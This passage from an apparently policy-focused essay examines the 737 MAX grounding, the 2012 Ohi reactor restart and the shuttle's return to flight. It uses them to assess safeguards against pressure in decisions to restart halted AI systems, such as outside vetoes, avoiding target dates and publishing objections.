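Some of the pressure came from inside the FAA. The Daily World's *FAA boss* cites an agency source who said managers had pressed technical staff to start testing Boeing's revised software before it was final, and that some staff had objected. On 14 November Dickson told employees in a video to take the time they needed, adding "I've got your back." He also promised not to approve the aircraft until he had flown it himself. In a memo to the agency's safety chief that day, seen by Shepardson (2019), he wrote that the path to approval was "not guided by a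 calendar or schedule".

On 12 December, FAA chief Dickson called in Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief as American pushes off return* (2019) quotes the email the FAA sent to members of Congress before the meeting. The agency called Boeing's schedule unrealistic and said Dickson wanted to address the perception that some of the company's statements were "designed to force FAA into taking quicker action". Afterwards, it reported that he had told Muilenburg to concentrate on the quality and timeliness of the data Boeing was submitting. According to AviationPros' *As 737 Max's Return Slips Out to Mid-February*, Dickson also reminded Muilenburg that the FAA controlled the review.

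Boeing gave up its December target the same day and fired Muilenburg later that month, RTÉ reports. With about 400 finished aircraft in storage, Boeing (2019) announced on 16 December that it would suspend production in January. Its next forecast, described in AVweb's *Boeing Pushes Estimated MAX Return To Midyear*, was also too early; the FAA lifted the grounding eleven months after the meeting. Regulators decided that pilots needed simulator training only after Boeing's original date had passed.

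Boeing and the airlines pressed for an end to the grounding, but only the FAA could approve it, and Dickson protected his staff by refusing to name a date. Pressure from Congress against a quick approval probably helped too. Southwest's chief executive welcomed the meeting, even though he said the grounding had cut the airline's operating income by $830 million that year. In December 2019 a quick approval would have been the riskier choice for Dickson personally, so his firmness is limited evidence of how a regulator behaves under pressure.

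### The Ohi reactors in 2012

Japan's last operating reactor shut down in May 2012, as the summer peak in electricity demand approached. The region around Osaka, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, expected a shortage. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda put the shortfall there at up to 15%. World Nuclear News' *Restart decisions rest with politicians* gives a forecast of 20% and reports that some people questioned the calculations.

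Ministers made the safety judgement themselves because the old regulator had lost the public's trust and the independent Nuclear Regulation Authority did not yet exist. In April they decided that reactors 3 and 4 at Kansai Electric's Ohi plant were safe and could restart once the local authorities agreed, according to NucNet's *Local commission backs plans to restart Ohi 3 and 4*. The reactors had passed the first stage of a stress test, an assessment of how a plant would cope with an extreme earthquake or tsunami. Critics wanted Kansai Electric to complete the second stage before restarting them.

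Noda defended the decision on television on 8 June. He argued that protecting people's lives meant both preventing another Fukushima and avoiding power cuts, which could kill people and put others out of work (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, *Press Conference by Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda*, 2012). He cited more than 40 public discussions among experts, but conceded that the safety standards were provisional and that the new regulator would have to review them. The government had drawn up 30 safety measures, and Kansai Electric had to set deadlines for them, so the company could apparently finish some after the restart.

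Ohi town and Fukui prefecture could refuse the restart. The town council agreed to it in May after considering residents' opinions and the livelihoods that depended on the plant, according to DW's *Local council approves reactor restart in Japan* (2012). Other governments in the region had no such power. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, reports that on 30 May a minister promised them that senior officials would monitor the plant on site, and they asked in response that the restart be only a "limited" measure. Nine days later Noda rejected that limit, saying that running the reactors only for the summer would not be enough.

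Fukui's governor seems to have had more influence. At the press conference, a reporter suggested that Noda was holding it at the governor's request, and Noda answered that he had all the prefecture's residents in mind. World Nuclear News' *Ohi reactors cleared for restart* reports that the governor consented on 16 June and the ministers made their final decision the same day. Reactor 3 was supplying power again by early July.

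The need for local consent delayed the restart by about two months and probably helped bring about the extra monitoring, but it did not produce an independent finding that the plant was safe. The ministers who judged the danger were also responsible for the electricity supply, and nobody independent seems to have established how large the shortage would be. A restart authority that gives weight to the harm a halt would cause should have someone independent check the estimate of that harm too.

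Noda's concern was real, given how many deaths economists later attributed to higher electricity prices and energy saving. He also had no quick way to get a better certifier. Waiting for the new regulator would have left Japan without the reactors for the summer, and its standards did not come into force until 2013. But the shortage justified, at most, running the reactors until it ended. Noda's other reasons, such as fuel prices and Japan's dependence on oil from the Middle East, were reasons to run reactors in general, and he could have waited for the regulator before acting on them.

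### The space shuttle's return to flight

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The investigation board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA, the US space agency, to carry out 15 of them before flying again. Those 15 were restart criteria written by outsiders, and NASA accepted them all.

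NASA's administrator appointed the Return to Flight Task Group, led by the former astronauts Stafford and Covey, to check the work. In its final assessment, in June 2005, the group found that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations (Return to Flight Task Group, 2005). The other three were to stop the tank from shedding debris, make the shuttle tough enough to withstand impacts, and develop an adequate way to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. The group warned that the tank could still shed pieces large enough to cripple a shuttle. But it did not consider the shuttle inherently unsafe, and it stressed that only NASA could decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

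According to *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), seven members of the panel thought that the schedule NASA set for itself had made the repair worse. Ten days after the accident, NASA planned the next launch for 3 April 2003. The date then slipped thirteen more times, and it was usually only a few months away, so engineers kept choosing whatever could be ready soon. They picked the sensors for inspecting the wings before they knew how small a hole the sensors had to detect. They also left a heater off part of the tank, and NASA later had to bring the shuttle back from the launch pad to fit it.

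Staff repeatedly told the seven members that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known they had two years, so the pressure did not save time. It also weakened the criteria for resuming flights. When it became clear that no method for repairing the heat shield would be ready, the shuttle programme decided that the first flight no longer needed one.

NASA did not receive these criticisms before the launch. The seven members state that they had written them by then, but *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (Government Executive, 2005) reports that the panel left them out of the summary it gave NASA. The article adds that William Readdy, who had led the return-to-flight effort, was troubled by this and said the members had rewritten their text after lift-off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, had the dissent published with the final report in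 August.

Just over two minutes after the shuttle *Discovery* took off on 26 July 2005, a piece of foam about a yard long broke away from a ramp on the side of its fuel tank and passed under the right wing without hitting it. Engineers had considered removing the ramp but kept it, partly because it had caused few problems before (Harwood 2005, *Foam loss grounds shuttle fleet again*). "We were wrong," said the programme manager, Bill Parsons. His deputy, Wayne Hale, thought the result would have been really bad if the foam had come off earlier in the climb. NASA grounded the fleet the next day. It had planned the next flight for September (FlightGlobal, *Foam loss on Discovery's external tank prompts indefinite suspension of next mission*), but no shuttle flew again until July 2006.

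NASA removed the ramp, and engineers then worried about the foam covering 37 metal fittings on the tank. The agency's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both formally recorded that they opposed launching. Administrator Griffin overruled them. He told reporters at a briefing transcribed by NASA (2006) that "advisors advise" and the administrator decides. He said the President planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and that waiting could force NASA to rush six flights in the final year to complete the International Space Station.

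Neither man appealed. O'Connor explains in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) that he considered the risk to the vehicle unacceptable but not the risk to the crew, who could shelter on the space station if the foam damaged the shuttle. The mission was the first shuttle flight with a risk that NASA had formally classified as unacceptable, and it ended safely.

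Griffin could have refused either launch, but he was also responsible for finishing the station. In 2006, unlike in 2005, the objections were public before the launch, and he had to answer them with reasons others could examine.

### How well the safeguards worked

The three episodes tested four possible safeguards against pressure.

| Safeguard | 737 MAX, 2019 | Ohi, 2012 | Shuttle, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
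| No target date for the return | Yes, at the FAA | No; ministers wanted power for the summer | No; fourteen changes of date |
| Certifier separate from those who want the restart | Yes | No | Partly; outsiders checked the work, but NASA judged the remaining risk |
| Objections published before the restart | Some, through the press | Yes, from outside critics | No, but yes in 2006 |
| Outsider with a veto | Yes, the FAA | Yes, Ohi town and Fukui prefecture | No |

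The power to veto a restart seems to have mattered most. The Stafford-Covey group knew more about foam than Fukui's governor knew about reactors, but only the governor could hold up a restart. If NASA had needed the group's approval, the three unmet recommendations would have kept the shuttle on the ground, or at least forced NASA to argue openly for changing them. A veto also has to be held by the right body, since Ohi's council represented people who depended on the plant for their living.

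Refusing to set a target date is hard because engineers need a schedule to organise their work. NASA's mistake was to choose a launch date before it knew how much work there was. The same problem could arise under a rule that lets a halt lapse. If the system restarts when the deadline for reviewing the evidence passes, that deadline becomes the investigators' target date. The deadline does little harm if the system stays off until somebody decides to restart it.

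After the Columbia accident, NASA gave its chief engineer's office technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, so that budgets and schedules would not influence its advice. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, could therefore object to a shuttle launch in 2006, but NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, could still overrule him. A restart rule for AI systems could require such objections to be published, along with a written reply from the restart authority. Publishing them would take little effort, and details that would help attackers could stay secret until the developer had fixed the fault.

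These three episodes were chosen because the pressure was conspicuous, so they cannot show how often pressure changes a decision. An official who gives way quietly and is lucky seldom makes the news. The FAA also had a veto, support in Congress and foreign regulators checking its work, and no one can tell from a single case which of these was decisive. The outcomes are weak evidence of whether a decision was sound, because a restart with a 5% chance of disaster turns out well 19 times in 20, and the foam in 2005 missed the shuttle by luck. The cases also don't show whether the FAA waited too long.

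### What differs for AI

An AI developer can lose customers to rivals within days of a halt. When Fable 5 went offline, companies rushed to competing models. Airlines, by contrast, could not quickly replace the grounded 737 MAX, and Ryanair had to scale back its growth plans because it expected to get barely half of the 58 planes it was waiting for. Customers who can switch have less reason to demand a restart, but the developer has more reason to want one because those customers may never come back.

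If a halted developer permanently loses 2% of its remaining customers each week, it will have lost about 5% of them after 18 days, the length of the Fable 5 halt, and 83% after twenty months, the length of the American grounding of the 737 MAX. A developer facing a halt that long would probably stop asking to restart the old model and release a successor instead. Much of the pressure would then be about whether the successor counts as the halted system.

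Even customers who can switch to a substitute may lose a lot during a halt. Axios reports that in early testing the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand. Customers with no substitute, such as a hospital that has replaced its booking clerks, would press hardest for a restart and have the best case for one. Governments can reduce this pressure in advance by requiring essential services to show they can run without an AI system for a set period, since businesses otherwise have little reason to pay for a backup they may never need.

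National competition could pressure the halting authority itself, much as the electricity shortage pressured Noda's ministers. An official who believes that a halt is helping China has a reason to end it that is unrelated to the system's safety. The claim that a halt helps China is harder to check than a forecast of electricity demand, because it depends on what foreign developers will do and how much a delay of a few months matters. If officials rely on this claim, they should at least have to state it separately from the safety finding, so that it doesn't obscure a weak finding.

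The Fable 5 decision had few of the safeguards in the table. The testers and the restart authority belonged to the same department, which Anthropic was lobbying that spring. No published rule gave anyone outside the department a veto, and if any tester objected, the objection has not been published.

Developers want a more predictable process. In June OpenAI, which had delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, complained that such a procedure should not become the long-term default. OpenAI and Anthropic were both pressing the administration to set out in advance how it would review new models. Fixed rules could also protect officials from pressure, because a company has less to gain from lobbying over a single restart if the criteria and the certifier are already settled.

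The AI companies have also acknowledged the pressure from competition. Perez reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei's September proposal, which the heads of three rival companies endorsed, included coordinated checkpoints for new capabilities and embedded evaluators. The companies would hardly need to coordinate if each could slow down alone without falling behind. Their endorsement is weaker evidence that they will coordinate, since they gave up nothing by making it.

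If every leading developer stopped at the same checkpoints, a company still repairing a fault would fall behind more slowly. But Perez points out that these proposals concern the pace of development and don't settle how to stop a system that is already running. An emergency halt is unplanned and usually affects one company while its rivals carry on. To relieve that company, the others would have to hold back comparable models until it finished its repair. That would be reasonable if their models might have the same fault. Otherwise, their customers would lose safe systems because of another company's mistake, and the companies would have a strong incentive to break the agreement.
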